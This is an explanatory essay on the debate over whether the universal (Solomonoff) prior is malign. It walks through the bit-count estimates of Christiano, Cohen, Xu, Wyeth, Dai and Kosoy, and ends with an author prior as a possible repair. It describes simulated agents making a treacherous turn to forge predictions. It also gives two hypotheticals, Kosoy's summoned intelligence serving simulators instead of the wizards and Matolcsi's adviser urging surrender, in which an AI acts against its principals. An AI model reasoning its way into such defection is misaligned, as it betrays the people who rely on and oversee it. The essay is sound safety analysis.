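Xu replies that an agent-controlled program contains no such instruction. The same laws and starting pattern produce both the accurate pages and the lie, just as the same laws of physics produce both a spy's years of loyal service and the betrayal. The inhabitants send accurate text at first because a program that gets one character wrong loses its influence on later predictions. They lie when they expect to gain more from the lie than from keeping that influence. Christiano calls this a treacherous turn.

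He also argues that the honest phase does not reduce their weight on average. If the inhabitants send texts in the same proportions as people feed such texts into the prior, no other forecast has a lower average log loss over those texts, so the inhabitants' share of the weight can be expected to grow as the data come in. This average covers every place where someone uses the prior for an important decision, so it gives no guarantee about one writer, whose book the inhabitants might have judged very unlikely.

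The lie adds no length to the program, but it makes the output less probable, because some civilisations may predict honestly for ever and others may lie at a different moment. If a civilisation is equally likely to choose any of 1,024 moments to lie, the chance that it chooses page 301 is one in 1,024, a penalty of ten bits. The lie also works only once, because the program is ruled out when the writer types her real page, which differs from the predicted one.

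Cole Wyeth argues in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025) that a predictor should eventually learn that agents do not intervene in its world. He assumes that agents intervene at pivotal moments and that such moments have short descriptions. Only 2^k moments can have a description of k bits, so moments with short descriptions become rarer as history goes on. Each one that passes without interference is evidence against the programs whose inhabitants would have lied at it. However, description lengths grow so slowly that the predictor could suspect interference for many years, perhaps most strongly around important decisions.

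Cohen raises a different difficulty. Inhabitants who think an outside computer is simulating them may believe that their first error will stop the simulation and kill them. Most would presumably vote against making one deliberately. Christiano answers that the prior is a mathematical object, so the inhabitants' weight in it does not depend on any computer running their program. Inhabitants who accept this need not fear a deliberate error, but Cohen may still be right that most would vote against it.

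### A tape the inhabitants cannot read

The most technical dispute is over whether the inhabitants could control the output at all. Cohen describes a machine with a read-only input tape, read-write work tapes, and a write-only output tape. The simulated world exists on the work tapes. Nothing there depends on what is on the output tape, so no experiment by the inhabitants can reveal that tape's contents.

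In Cohen's example the machine has ten states, one input tape, two work tapes and two symbols, which gives 80 possible combinations of state and symbols. For each combination, the machine's table specifies whether to write a zero, a one or nothing. That makes 3^80 possible sets of output instructions, so picking one takes about 127 bits. The inhabitants might infer the rest of the table from their physics, but these 80 entries have no effect on anything they can observe. For every table that writes a one at some point, another table of the same length writes a zero there.

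Cohen concludes that building a conspicuous signal is useless because a signal that stands out to the inhabitants has no special connection to the output tape. He adds that simple places are poor candidates for the source of the output anyway. A program that has matched a long stretch of rich data, such as a book, is probably among the simplest that could produce those data, so its output must reflect the complicated parts of its world. To change that output, the inhabitants would have to change the complicated things they care about most, such as the development of their society, without knowing which change produced which bit.

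Christiano makes two replies. The first is that the symmetry between zeros and ones does little harm, because the inhabitants want to send a whole text rather than one bit. Suppose they send the book and the forged page as flashes of light, using one colour for ones and another for zeros. If the read-out rule treats the colours the other way round, every bit is reversed. The first character is then wrong, so that program is ruled out before it can predict page 301. A rule that decodes the first 300 pages correctly also decodes the forged page correctly. A wrong guess about the rule therefore reduces the inhabitants' weight but doesn't corrupt the forged page in the programs that remain.

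The inhabitants can also send many copies of the text. They might arrange star-sized clumps of matter, repeat the text in a quadrillion places, control the most energetic events in their universe, or fix the value of one cell for many time steps. Each signal matches a different set of read-out rules. Christiano stresses that the inhabitants can ignore the vast majority of rules, because those rules print nothing of interest. If the rules they satisfy have a combined weight of 2^-40, not knowing which rule applies adds 40 bits to the count.

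He illustrates this with figures he calls arbitrary. A random camera on Earth might match a fraction 2^-1,000 of all rules, while the highest-energy events in a universe might match 2^-600. These figures would give a deliberate signal a 400-bit advantage, but nobody has counted the rules. It is easier to defend the underlying argument that a deliberate signal takes less machinery to read. No ordinary step in a small machine's table corresponds to the magnetisation of one patch on a moving hard disk, so a program needs a great deal of added machinery to read a disk, and less to read a signal made for easy reading.

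Cohen answers that the inhabitants have no evidence about the read-out rule, so no amount of effort or intelligence can make their guess better than the prior distribution over such rules. Christiano agrees, and thinks this is enough for his purposes. Inhabitants who guess from the prior choose the signals that the most probable rules would pick up, whereas the maker of an ordinary camera did not choose its design for that purpose.

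Later in the exchange, Cohen concedes that the inhabitants have some control over the output, but still considers this control very slight and imprecise. Suppose they want the output to contain a particular 1,000-bit string. Writing the string down somewhere in their world makes this more likely, because it shortens the string's description given that world, and the output is more likely to contain strings with short descriptions.

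The write-only tape therefore makes manipulation harder but not impossible. Inhabitants who only wanted the next bit to be a one would fail, because they would gain nothing from matching the earlier text. Those who want to write a known book with an ending they choose can succeed, but only under some rules.

### When the reading starts

A program that reads a cell from the first moment of its world prints many bits before life exists. The inhabitants cannot change those bits, which will almost certainly fail to match the book, so they need a rule that starts reading late. Wyeth credits the researcher Abram Demski with the worry that specifying a very late start time may take too many bits.

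For most late times it would, but a few enormous numbers, such as 10^60, have short descriptions. Inhabitants who know which times are easiest to name could prepare the text for each of them. Xu adds that the direct world program also has to start late, when the writer begins her book, so both programs need extra bits for a late start. However, the inhabitants can choose a starting time for its short description, whereas the writer did not choose hers for that reason.

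The program could do without a clock if it could detect the arrival of intelligent life, but that would require a definition of intelligence. Wyeth points out that this would undermine the argument, since a program could use the same definition to find the person making the prediction without simulating another world.

A trigger sequence is a more promising idea. The program reads one place in its world and starts printing only after a particular short pattern appears there. If nature never produces the pattern, the inhabitants have as long as they like to develop, study their physics and prepare the text. They then write the trigger, followed by the text. They don't need to know which trigger is right, because they can work through a list and write the whole text after each entry.

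The pattern must be easy to describe and very unlikely to occur by accident. If the watched cell behaved like a series of coin flips, any given pattern of 200 bits would take around 10^60 readings to appear. Some patterns of that length, such as the first 200 binary digits of pi, have a short description. But simulated worlds are less random than coin flips. Cells in the Game of Life often stop changing or fall into a short cycle, so the simplest patterns, such as a long run of zeros, would set off the trigger too early.

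The interval between readings also has to suit the inhabitants. If the program reads its cell at every tick, they may be unable to reset it fast enough, since no influence in the Game of Life travels faster than one cell per tick. They could calculate the whole book beforehand and send it as a stream, or they could look for a rule that reads the cell less often, which may take hardly any more bits.

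### Simulating someone who uses the prior

The inhabitants also need to know what to send. Nostalgebraist objects that their knowledge and their influence apply to different things. The universal prior is uncomputable, so no one in a computable world can use it exactly. If its users live in a world with uncomputable powers, the inhabitants of a computer program cannot simulate them. If its users live in a computable world, they use an approximation. The inhabitants can study that approximation, but their behaviour may not affect it.

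Time makes this worse if the inhabitants simulate a world in which someone is running such an approximation, and the approximation runs the inhabitants' own program as one of its hypotheses. Their simulation then contains a slower copy of themselves. If the copy runs 1,000 times more slowly, then a million years into the project it has lived through only 1,000 years. By the time the copy reaches the moment when the program prints the crucial bits, that moment is far in the inhabitants' own past, so they can no longer choose the bits.

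People who need an answer in finite time would also tend to favour fast programs, and so would give very little weight to one that simulates a whole universe. In nostalgebraist's view, then, the inhabitants can influence the universal prior, which they cannot reason about well enough, but not the practical methods that they can reason about.

Defenders reply that useful knowledge does not require a complete simulation. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how the officials will weigh the advice without building a copy of the government and the other nine experts. A chess program can choose good moves even if it assumes that its opponent's moves far ahead will be random. Another commenter imagines a small, deterministic universe with a nearby centre. Its inhabitants could leave a plaque there without simulating any outsider, and any outsider whose program printed what lay at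 the centre would read it.

The plaque example shows that influence is possible without self-simulation, but a message to whoever happens to look is much easier to write than 300 pages of a particular book with a useful lie at the end. Nostalgebraist accepts that inhabitants might guess the read-out rule from past use, but mainly doubts that they could work out which output would serve them in someone else's distant future.

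The objection does not stop the inhabitants from simulating the writer's typing up to page 300, because her world up to that point need not contain a copy of them. The loop appears when they ask whether anyone will use the prior to predict page 301, how much weight that person's version of it gives their program, and what a false page would lead that person to do. Errors in these answers weaken the motive for the lie and the choice of target, but the inhabitants can still copy the text.

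David Matolcsi (2024), in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument*, thinks that the concern depends little on the universal prior and that a more general argument can replace the one based on it. If he is right, an objection based on uncomputability defeats the universal prior version of the concern but not the general one. The objection would still matter for page 301, where the forecast comes from the universal prior.

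### Whether a small error changes everything

The defenders next treat the inhabitants' approximation as perfect. Theorists in many fields study an ideal case and then correct for small departures from it. Nostalgebraist replies that this method sometimes fails completely, and borrows the term "singular perturbation" for problems in which a tiny change makes the solution qualitatively different.

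For example, the equation εx² + x − 1 = 0 has one solution, x = 1, when ε is zero. When ε is 0.001, it has a solution near 1 and a second one near −1,001. Making ε smaller pushes the second solution further away without removing it. Someone who studied only the case where ε is zero would never learn that the second solution exists. Nostalgebraist's own example is the thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing, which occupies almost no space but has a large effect on flight.

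If the inhabitants of the simulated world had a perfect copy of the prior, the reasoning would be circular, because the prior contains programs whose inhabitants consult the same prior. With an imperfect copy, the inhabitants instead study an approximation, which contains rougher versions of inhabitants who study a rougher approximation, and so on. An error of 1% at each level could grow to 100% after 100 levels, or it could fade away, and nobody has worked out which. The inhabitants also cannot make the error as small as they like, because the prior is uncomputable.

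Results by Li and Teng and by Neth give nostalgebraist some support. They show that approximations can differ from the prior or from each other, so inhabitants who understood one person's approximation well might misjudge another's. But neither result covers agents who are trying to influence a prior, so neither settles the dispute.

The main defender in this exchange agrees that the argument would fail if the problem were singular, but thinks it probably isn't. He cites reflective oracles, which are imaginary devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. They avoid contradiction by answering randomly when no definite answer would be consistent. Another participant doubts that this helps. If the inhabitants always do the opposite of what the oracle predicts, the only consistent answer is a coin flip, which gives them no information. If they do whatever it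 predicts, many answers are consistent, and nothing determines which one it gives.

The defender replies that partial knowledge could be enough. If the inhabitants have 2^100 possible actions and only two are consistent, the oracle has supplied 99 of the 100 bits. The other participant grants that dependence on the oracle does not always destroy information, but says further progress needs a proper mathematical model. Without one, the claims that good approximations suffice and that they fail both rest on analogies, the first with chess and experts and the second with air and wings.

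### Cohen's itemised estimate

After the argument about the output tape, Cohen gave his own estimates for the steps. The ranges are wide, and each covers where he thought his best guess would probably be after another hour of work.

| What has to happen | Best guess, in bits | Range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Consequentialists emerge | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not already begun | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess a read-out rule that they can control | 40, later 25 | 18–150, later 15–60 |
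| They decide to imitate texts that matter to decision-makers | 15 | 8–35 |
| They decide to lie | 5 | 1–12 |

The best guesses add up to 96 bits, or 81 with the later figure for the read-out rule. Cohen, Christiano's leading critic in this exchange, therefore reaches a lower total than the 128 bits Xu gives for a Game of Life universe, even though Xu doesn't count any bits for motive. Cohen still objects that a program without inhabitants could pick out the same texts in about 30 bits.

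The last two rows come to 20 bits, which means about one civilisation in a million attempts the whole plan. Christiano finds this surprisingly low but not indefensible. His own figure of one in 1,000 would lower the count by 10 bits.

Some rows are better supported than others. The lie needs no code of its own because of how such programs work. There is also an argument for counting bits for guessing the read-out rule, though the number is a guess. The 18 bits for the emergence of life assume that some tiny program has inhabitants, and no one has found such a program. The 15 bits for motive depend on an estimate of the psychology of unknown beings.

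Wyeth was once a sceptic but now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw. He changed his mind partly because the universal prior does not assume that its own calculations take place inside the world it predicts. It therefore assigns a low probability to observations coming from a computer or a brain rather than, say, the inside of a star. Agents who want to influence decision-makers would concentrate on those observations. But he doubts that all the necessary conditions hold at once. The agents' world must be simple, produce life fairly quickly and have computing power to spare. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about worlds they can never visit, which he suspects is a philosophical mistake. He guesses that the prior probably isn't malign in practice.

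Cohen's 81 to 96 bits account for inhabitants who imitate important texts in general, but it takes more bits to single out this writer's 300 pages from the other texts those inhabitants might have chosen.

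## Comparing which program finds the writer more cheaply

Agents in another world who want to forge page 301 must first choose this writer's text from all the texts they could imitate, and that choice adds bits to the total length of their program. The direct world program locates the same text with coordinates and a read-out rule. The comparison depends mainly on how many bits each program needs to locate the text, because most of the other large terms are the same for both.

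### Bits that both programs need

The agents find the writer by simulating worlds, and ours is only one they could choose. If they choose worlds in proportion to their weights in the prior, they pick ours with a probability of about 2^-K, where K is the number of bits it takes to describe our laws and starting conditions. The direct world program needs the same K bits, so K cancels when the two programs are compared, whether our laws take Hutter's 16,000 bits or interstice's few hundred. The agent-controlled program also has to describe the agents' own world, which takes extra bits that the direct program doesn't need.

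Chance events also cancel out of the comparison, because the agents have to match them too. If quantum chance settled 5,000 yes-or-no questions that affected what the writer typed, both programs lose 5,000 bits. The agents can skip histories in which nobody makes important predictions, but if one history in 1,000 remains, skipping the others saves only 10 of the 5,000 bits.

The agents can therefore save at most the bits for the location and the read-out rule, not those for the quantum branches. All three together take 10,000 bits by interstice's estimate. The location takes about 330, but nobody knows how the rest divides between the rule and the branches. The agents can save at most 1,330 bits if the rule takes 1,000, and at most 8,330 if it takes 8,000.

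Xu's estimate needs a similar correction. Xu compares the 10 to 1,000 bytes that describe an inhabited universe with at least a megabyte of information about an important decision and the world around it, which seems to leave the agents an enormous margin. A commenter objected that the agents compete with the shortest true explanation of the data, not with the raw data, and Xu answered that the megabyte already refers to the shortest description. Even so, the margin would be smaller than this comparison suggests, because much of that megabyte would describe facts that the agents also have to match.

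When the lengths of the two programs are compared, the read-out rule is the main part that does not cancel. In the exchange that follows Cohen's *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, Christiano points out that the agents can look at their simulation of our world and work out what is going on, so their program contains no code for finding a manuscript on a hard disk.

### The importance update

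In Christiano's argument, the agents can also shorten the list of possible targets by considering only places where someone uses the prior to make an important decision. Interstice calls this the importance update.

Suppose our world contains 10^27 streams of data that someone could feed into a predictor, from manuscripts to thermometer readings. Choosing one at random takes about 90 bits. In an example of Christiano's, one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing. That leaves 10^12 streams, and choosing one of those takes about 40 bits, so updating on which streams are worth influencing saves about 50 bits. Agents choosing a planet can likewise ignore every planet that never develops life.

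A program without agents could save the same bits if it contained a short definition of importance. One commenter thought this should be possible, because a prediction that is useful to many people should be useful for a simple reason, and that reason should provide a short description of the text. Christiano replied that a camera some robot relies on is more important than other places on Earth, but no simpler to describe. The agents' program doesn't need a definition of importance, because the agents have goals and can judge for themselves which decisions would serve them.

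The agents can't save further bits by picking fewer targets. As Cohen explains, agents who imitated only one text would need no bits to choose it, but they would almost certainly choose someone else's. If each civilisation covers 1% of the important texts, it saves about 7 bits on each text it covers. But only 1% of civilisations then cover the writer's text, so specifying one that does takes about 7 more bits, which cancels the saving.

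The update also assumes that the agents can find users of the prior. Nostalgebraist's objection in *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* applies here, because nobody in a computable world uses the exact prior. The agents would have to look for people who use an approximation or reason about the prior in general terms, and decide which ones to count. If they chose poorly, they would spend some of their effort on texts that no user of the prior cares about, and the 50 bits would shrink.

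### The lexical update

Agents can narrow their targets again by considering only users whose reference machine gives the agents' own world a short program. In Christiano's story, a civilisation discovers that its whole physics is a Turing machine with 22 states. It has no philosophical reason to find such machines special, but it knows that computer scientists in some worlds use them to define simplicity. So it concentrates on those worlds, where the program for its own world has the most weight. Interstice calls this narrowing the lexical update.

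Xu guesses that between one in a million and one in a billion users have a suitable machine, which would save 20 to 30 bits. If the fraction is one in a million, the 10^12 important streams fall to a million, and choosing the writer's text takes 20 bits instead of 40.

Interstice at first doubted that this saving was real. Suppose our world is simple on machine U, and someone in it uses machine V for predictions. Agents with a short program on V can tell that their likely audience uses V. But in interstice's version of the argument, agents care most about worlds that are simple on their own machine, so agents on V would care less about a world that is simple on U. He expected the two effects to cancel on average. He still thought the prior was probably malign, because the importance update remained and seemed hard to write as a short program.

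Christiano replied that the direct world program has the same disadvantage. If the predictor uses V, that program also has to describe our world on V, however awkward that is, so the extra length cancels out. A direct description has to specify three more things: that the text matters to an important prediction, that the predictor uses V, and which of the remaining texts it is. In the running example these take 50, 20 and 20 bits, and the agents need only the last 20.

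Interstice recounted the bits and conceded the point. He imagined a short function that takes two machines, U and V, lists the places where someone uses V as a prior, and ranks them by their effect on worlds that are simple on U. A program without agents must describe both U and V. Agents on V need bits to explain their interest in worlds that are simple on U, but they don't need a description of V, because V is the machine that runs them.

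On this account, the saving is the length of V's description on V itself, which may be small. In Python, a program that runs another Python program can be as short as `exec(input())`, which is 13 characters, or 104 bits. The lexical update can matter in a close contest, but it is far too small to offset thousands of bits.

### A third kind of program

Besides the direct world program, Cohen describes another rival to the agents, a program that simulates many worlds, looks for texts on which important decisions depend, and prints one of them. No agents control the output of this search program, so it is never deceptive. Both the search program and the agents have to select the writer's text from the important ones, so Cohen leaves the bits for that selection out of the comparison. The comparison then depends on whether "texts that matter to decision-makers" has a shorter description than "what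 agents sometimes send".

Cohen's best guess is that the search takes 30 bits, with a range of 18 to 100, compared with 96 bits for agents who imitate important texts and then lie. Christiano finds it implausible that the search would be shorter. He expects that for any program that scans worlds for important predictions, there is a simpler one that scans for something agents could arrange, such as the most frequently repeated sequence or a record of the highest-energy event. Cohen replies that such a program would also have to combine several signals, or choose between them, and then turn them into bits. He thinks the two kinds of search are within 8 to 15 bits of each other.

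Thirty bits are less than four typed characters, which seems unlikely to be enough to define a decision-maker in terms of particles. Cohen's wording hides this difficulty, because "important" is a short description only for people who already understand the word. But Cohen's figures for the agents are also low, and an error that affected both programs equally would not change the comparison.

### The comparison in numbers

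The table leaves out our world's laws, its starting conditions and the chance events in its history because these cancel. Unless stated otherwise, it uses Cohen's figures for the agents, which total 91 bits before adding his 5 bits for the decision to lie. Only the last column includes those 5 bits.

| Assumptions | Shortest program without agents, in bits | Agent-controlled program, in bits | Weight with agents to weight without | Forged page 301 to real page 301 |
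|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Long read-out rule, important text | 330 + 8,000 = 8,330 | 91 + 20 = 111 | 2^8,219 to 1 | 1 to 31 |
| B. As A, but nine in ten civilisations lie on this page | 8,330 | 111 | 2^8,219 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| C. Short read-out rule, longer program for the agents' world | 330 + 500 = 830 | 863 + 40 = 903 | 1 to 2^73 | 1 to 3 × 10^23 |
| D. Search program available | 30 + 40 = 70 | 111 | 1 to 2^41 | 1 to 7 × 10^13 |
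| E. Long read-out rule, unimportant text | 8,330 | 91 + 110 = 201 | 2^8,129 to 1 | 1 to 10^9 |

Case A includes a kilobyte of code for reading the writer's computer. The agents don't need that code, and after both updates, specifying their target takes 20 bits. Their lead is so large that they would still have almost all the weight if Cohen had underestimated the bits for their world and motives by 1,000.

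Case C is close. The read-out rule takes only 500 bits, in the spirit of Finney's estimate. The agents' world takes 848 bits, as it would on a machine where the rules of the Game of Life are long, and their motive adds Cohen's 15 bits. Because the machine does not favour their world, they get no lexical update, and the choice of target takes 40 bits. The writer's program needs 73 fewer bits, or about nine bytes of code, but no one can estimate either program that precisely.

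In Case D, the agents get the lexical update and the search program does not, but the search program still needs fewer bits to find the writer. That would change if it needed more than 71 bits before choosing a text. If it needed 1,000 bits to define an important decision, the agents would need 929 fewer bits.

Christiano describes the outcome as nearly all or nothing. If the agents' programs are shorter than every program that picks out important predictions honestly, the agents control all of those predictions. If their programs are longer, the agents might capture a few predictions, but only a tiny fraction unless the lengths are very close.

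### Agents who do not lie

The last two columns of the table can differ widely because agents who copy the text honestly also support the real page 301. In case A, the direct world program has almost no weight, but the odds are still 31 to 1 that the forecast is right. These odds follow from Cohen's figure of 5 bits for the lie, which reflects his guess that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control their output do so because they think an error would end their simulation. Those civilisations keep predicting accurately.

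Christiano agrees that some agents would "play it straight", but he expects most to have an agenda and to distort the predictions at some point. Case B shows the forecast if most of them choose page 301. It has the same bit count as case A and differs only in the agents' psychology. We can therefore use a long read-out rule to establish that agents supply the text, but to show that the forecast is false we also need to know how often such agents lie and whether they would lie on this page.

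Even in case B, the agents may not agree on a forgery. If nine civilisations with equal weight each send a different page, each forgery is only as probable as the real page.

### A page on which nothing depends

Most pages of most books do not guide an important decision, so agents have little reason to imitate them. The importance update then puts the agents at a disadvantage. The assumption in Case E is that they devote one millionth of their effort to unimportant texts, which adds 20 bits. That effort is spread over all 10^27 streams of data, so specifying the writer's stream takes another 90 bits. The total is 110 bits, compared with 20 for an important text.

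With a long read-out rule, the agents still have nearly all the weight, but they gain nothing by lying, and the table assumes that only one agent in a billion lies. The forecast for page 301 is then about as reliable as it would be without the agents. If they never imitate unimportant texts, their programs do not print the 300 pages, and the direct world program or a text-only program makes the forecast.

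Xu also raises the possibility that some agents want to make good predictions for their own sake, even about unimportant texts. These agents would not need to lie to get what they want. Xu is unsure whether they would do any harm, but notes that they might prefer our world to become more predictable.

An unimportant page can also come before an important one. Suppose a government will use the prior to predict page 900 because it expects the writer to reveal a state secret there. The agents then have a strong reason to copy the first 899 pages honestly, including page 301.

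Matolcsi makes a similar point in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*. He imagines a superintelligent adviser that concludes it is probably in a simulation and therefore advises its government to surrender territory. A farmer there asks why anyone would simulate his life in detail just to influence the adviser. The adviser agrees that this would be a good argument for the farmer, if he existed. Someone making a pivotal decision has more reason to suspect manipulation than someone making a minor one, even though they live in the same world.

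### A trillion copies of our world

In the comparison so far, agents send a text through a signal that is easy to read. In a reply to Wyeth, Wei Dai described a version in which they do not need such a signal.

Dai supposes that two worlds have the same deterministic physics but different starting conditions. One is ours. In the other, a civilisation has spread through its universe and built a trillion full-scale physical reconstructions of our world, each with hidden nanobots that can interfere with crucial events.

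Dai's length formula then gives each reconstruction roughly the same weight as the original. The laws are the same, the starting conditions differ but may be equally simple, and a pointer to a reconstructed planet is about as long as a pointer to a natural one. The civilisation and its nanobots add no length, because they arise as the simulation runs. Specifying the writer's location and the read-out rule takes the same number of bits in both worlds, because her reconstructed computer works just as her original one does. The civilisation's advantage therefore comes from the number of copies, and a trillion copies give it an advantage of 40 bits.

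The argument depends on civilisations like ours later building reconstructions fairly often. If only one in 1,000 does so, the advantage falls by 10 bits to 30 bits, which is still a factor of a billion. Quantum chance doesn't remove the advantage either. If each reconstruction follows its own random history, only a small fraction of them contain the writer's 300 pages, but the original has the same small probability of producing those pages.

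Dai also explains how the advantage could last. After interfering with one reconstruction, the civilisation can shut it down and use the resources for a new one, based on a copy it has left alone. The total weight of the reconstructions then does not fall as we observe more events without interference.

Simulators also outweigh the real world in Matolcsi's more general version of the concern, but they do so by running many simulations. In the version based on the universal prior, they may run only one, and increase the weight of its text by running it in a place with a very short description.

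A trillion reconstructions outweigh the original, but the honest copies, in which nobody changes page 301, still contain the writer's real page. If the civilisation changes that page in one reconstruction out of a billion, there are about 1,000 forged pages and nearly a trillion real ones. We may therefore be justified in predicting that something will go wrong somewhere in our future without being justified in predicting that page 301 is forged.

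### What changed Wyeth's mind

Wyeth originally rejected Christiano's malign prior argument because agents who simulate our world also have to specify a planet. If both descriptions need the same pointer, the one that goes through the agents is longer, because it also has to describe their world. He also thought that a predictor that took simulations seriously would be right to do so, so this would not count as an attack. In *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*, he accepts that the pointers differ. Because the agents care only about decision-makers, the description that goes through them can omit most of the pointer to an inhabited planet, which the direct description has to include.

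The question is then whether specifying the agents' physics takes more bits than pointing to someone making predictions. Wyeth is unsure, but argues that the agents' advantage can't be very large. Their world produces intelligent life that spreads through it, so a program for that world is also a rough definition of intelligence. An honest program could use this definition by running the agents' world, identifying what spreads through it, and searching our world for the same kind of thing.

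If this works, the lead of more than 8,000 bits in case A mostly disappears, because an honest program can reuse whatever makes the agent-controlled program short. But the honest program also needs code to recognise similar beings under different physics and then to find and read their data, which the agents do by thinking. Wyeth doesn't estimate how long that code would be.

According to Wyeth, the agents need a simple world, early life and spare computing power, and they may also have to coordinate with rivals in other worlds. Coordination is difficult because civilisations that cannot compute the universal prior may be unable to reason accurately about one another.

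Our own world also has to be computable, and preferably simple, or the agents would need many more simulations to include it. People here have to be able to reason about the agents, because otherwise the agents can't influence their decisions. Wyeth thinks that even if all these conditions hold, the agents do not start far ahead of the alternatives, and that they lose weight over time, so he guesses that the prior is not malign in practice. Dai's recycled simulations are a reply to the claim about lost weight, but they require a civilisation that keeps building them.

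Wyeth explains why the argument still seems odd to him by comparing it to an argument for the existence of God. In that argument, being a thinking being and not a rock is surprising, so perhaps another thinking being made the world and takes an interest in people like itself. Someone who already expects to be a thinking being has no surprise to explain, but that expectation is not built into the universal prior.

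### Why the predictor's own inputs matter

Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, thinks the problem would remain if we replaced the universal prior with another method that favours simple explanations. In a review of Xu's essay, she blames the form of the hypotheses, which she calls cartesian after Descartes, who separated the mind from the physical world. Each hypothesis has to predict the predictor's own inputs, such as the characters of a text, so it needs a bridge rule, such as the pointer and read-out rule in the direct world program.

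Kosoy illustrates the problem with a story. Wizards summon a highly intelligent being to save their world. It soon learns the laws of that world, but these do not explain why it sees the world from its own position and not from a milkmaid's. It then works out that civilisations in simple universes have a reason to simulate its point of view, and to do so in a place with a short description so that it will conclude it is in their simulation. It accepts the conclusion and starts to serve the simulators instead of the wizards.

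The attack works only if the predictor favours simple explanations, its hypotheses refer directly to its own inputs, and it reasons well enough to work out which civilisations exist in simple universes and what they would do. Kosoy thinks any powerful reasoner must favour simplicity. She also thinks it is dangerous to rely on the predictor's lack of ability, because that safeguard fails as soon as the predictor improves. A robust defence would therefore probably have to change what the hypotheses refer to.

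Her diagnosis fits the figures in case A, where almost all of the agents' lead comes from the read-out rule. It fits Dai's version less well, because there the agents' world and ours need equally long bridge rules and the agents' advantage comes from the number of copies. In case D, an honest program has a bridge rule short enough to win, so bridge rules help agents only if agents can make them much shorter than anyone else can.

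### Hypotheses about the world

Kosoy proposes infra-Bayesian physicalism as a repair. The host's summary in AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022) describes infra-Bayesianism as combining imprecise probabilities with a coherent way to update beliefs and make a series of decisions. Imprecise probabilities let a reasoner consider a set of distributions when it cannot settle on one. In the physicalist version, hypotheses describe the physical world and the results of computations, and a fixed mathematical rule determines which computations a given world runs. The predictor is one of those computations, so no hypothesis needs its own bridge rule.

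This would take the bits needed to locate the writer out of the comparison between hypotheses. Someone asking about page 301 must still specify the writer, but they can do so in the question, where the specification has the same length for every hypothesis. The agents then can't gain an advantage by offering a shorter read-out rule. Kosoy asks what a malign hypothesis could explain about the laws of physics that the true one does not. She expects that different reasoners in the same world would come to agree, but has not proved it.

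Kosoy claims only that malign hypotheses would lose their enormous lead, not that they would disappear. This would make other safeguards usable. One is a confidence threshold, under which a system acts only if every hypothesis with enough weight supports the action. Christiano points out that this requires the honest hypothesis to be within about 30 bits of the malign ones, which means having at least about a billionth of their weight. With a lower threshold, so many hypotheses would count that the system would hardly ever act.

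Christiano agrees that the repair removes one of the agents' advantages, but doubts that it brings the honest hypothesis close enough. The agents would still benefit from the importance update. He thinks a system should judge actions by their consequences for everything it values, and use predictions only to help make that judgment. Simulations might then dominate what it expects to experience without dominating its choices.

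Matolcsi reaches a similar view by considering a bet. Money is worth almost nothing to him if he is in a small simulation that will soon end, but in the real world he can use it to affect the whole future. He therefore bets as if he were in the real world, even when he thinks a simulation is more likely. This reasoning protects people who have decisions to make, but it doesn't help someone who only wants the probability of page 301, because that probability doesn't depend on what is at stake. Kosoy adds that a machine that must learn what to value by observing people could be deceived about those values in the same way.

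*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) also puts the predictor inside the world. Standard theories treat an agent as separate from its environment, but in this one each hypothesis is a universe that contains both. The agent predicts its own actions as well as what it will perceive, and its prior gives more weight to simpler universes. The main purpose is to let agents reason about others that are reasoning about them. Two similar agents can conclude that they will probably act alike, and this can lead them to cooperate where standard game theory predicts that they will not.

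This changes what the hypotheses contain, but locating the agent still adds to a program's length. In the theory of Meulemans and colleagues, a universe is still a source of one agent's perceptions and actions. A program that generates them from fundamental physics therefore needs a bridge rule to find that agent in the simulated world and translate physical events into its perceptions. Agents who can provide a shorter bridge rule keep their advantage.

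The theory may even remove an obstacle to the attack. Wyeth and nostalgebraist doubt whether agents can reason well enough about users of the prior, but the theory uses reflective oracles, and those doubts would be less justified in a world with such an oracle. Christiano has said that replacing the universal prior with a reflective oracle seems to leave the same problem.

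## Building a prior over human authors instead

The universal prior gives weight to every program, so programs that simulate worlds can compete to supply page 301. A narrower prior, called an author prior, could give weight only to human writers and their circumstances. A predictor that used it would infer which person, in which situation, would have written the 300 pages.

### A sum over writers

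The author prior gives a text x this probability:

P(x) = the sum of p(a) × P(x given a), over every author a.

The weight we give author a before we see the text x is p(a), and the weights add up to one. P(x given a) is the probability that a would write x. To predict the next page, we average the authors' probabilities for it, weighting each author by p(a) × P(x given a).

The letter a has to stand for the person, what she knows, her purpose and the setting in which she writes, because the same woman writes differently to her bank than in the last chapter of a novel. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) splits this into a persona, meaning the traits, values and habits of style that persist across one speaker's documents, and a situation, which changes from document to document. Together, they predict what the speaker does.

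If the class really contains only human authors, agent-controlled programs have zero weight. No evidence can change this, because Bayes' rule multiplies a hypothesis's starting weight by the probability it gave the text, so a weight of zero stays zero. This removes the agents' lead even in the case most favourable to them, where they led the best program without agents by 2^8,219 to 1. The class still includes human writers who mean to mislead their readers, but if such a writer wrote the text, her misleading page is the real page 301, and a forecast that expects it is correct.

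The same rule excludes everything else that is not a human author, so the prior may predict badly when no author in its class fits the text well.

### Updating on one word

The dispute over who wrote some of the *Federalist* papers shows how the weights change. Alexander Hamilton, John Jay and James Madison published the papers anonymously in 1787 and 1788 to persuade New Yorkers to ratify the United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both had claims to 12 of the 77 essays. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem*, Mosteller and Wallace (1963) compared the two men's use of common words and applied Bayes' theorem to the counts.

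Their best single clue was the word "upon". Hamilton used it about three times per 1,000 words and Madison about once per 6,000. If a writer uses a word at a steady rate, with m uses expected in a passage, the Poisson law gives the probability of exactly k uses as e^-m × m^k / k!. For a passage of 2,000 words, m is 6 for Hamilton and 1/3 for Madison. The table adds an invented third writer who uses the word once per 1,000 words and starts with a smaller weight.

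| Writer | Starting weight | Chance of no "upon" | Weight after none | Weight after four |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Hamilton | 45% | 0.25% | 0.3% | 86.8% |
| Madison | 45% | 71.7% | 95.7% | 0.2% |
| Third writer | 10% | 13.5% | 4.0% | 13.0% |
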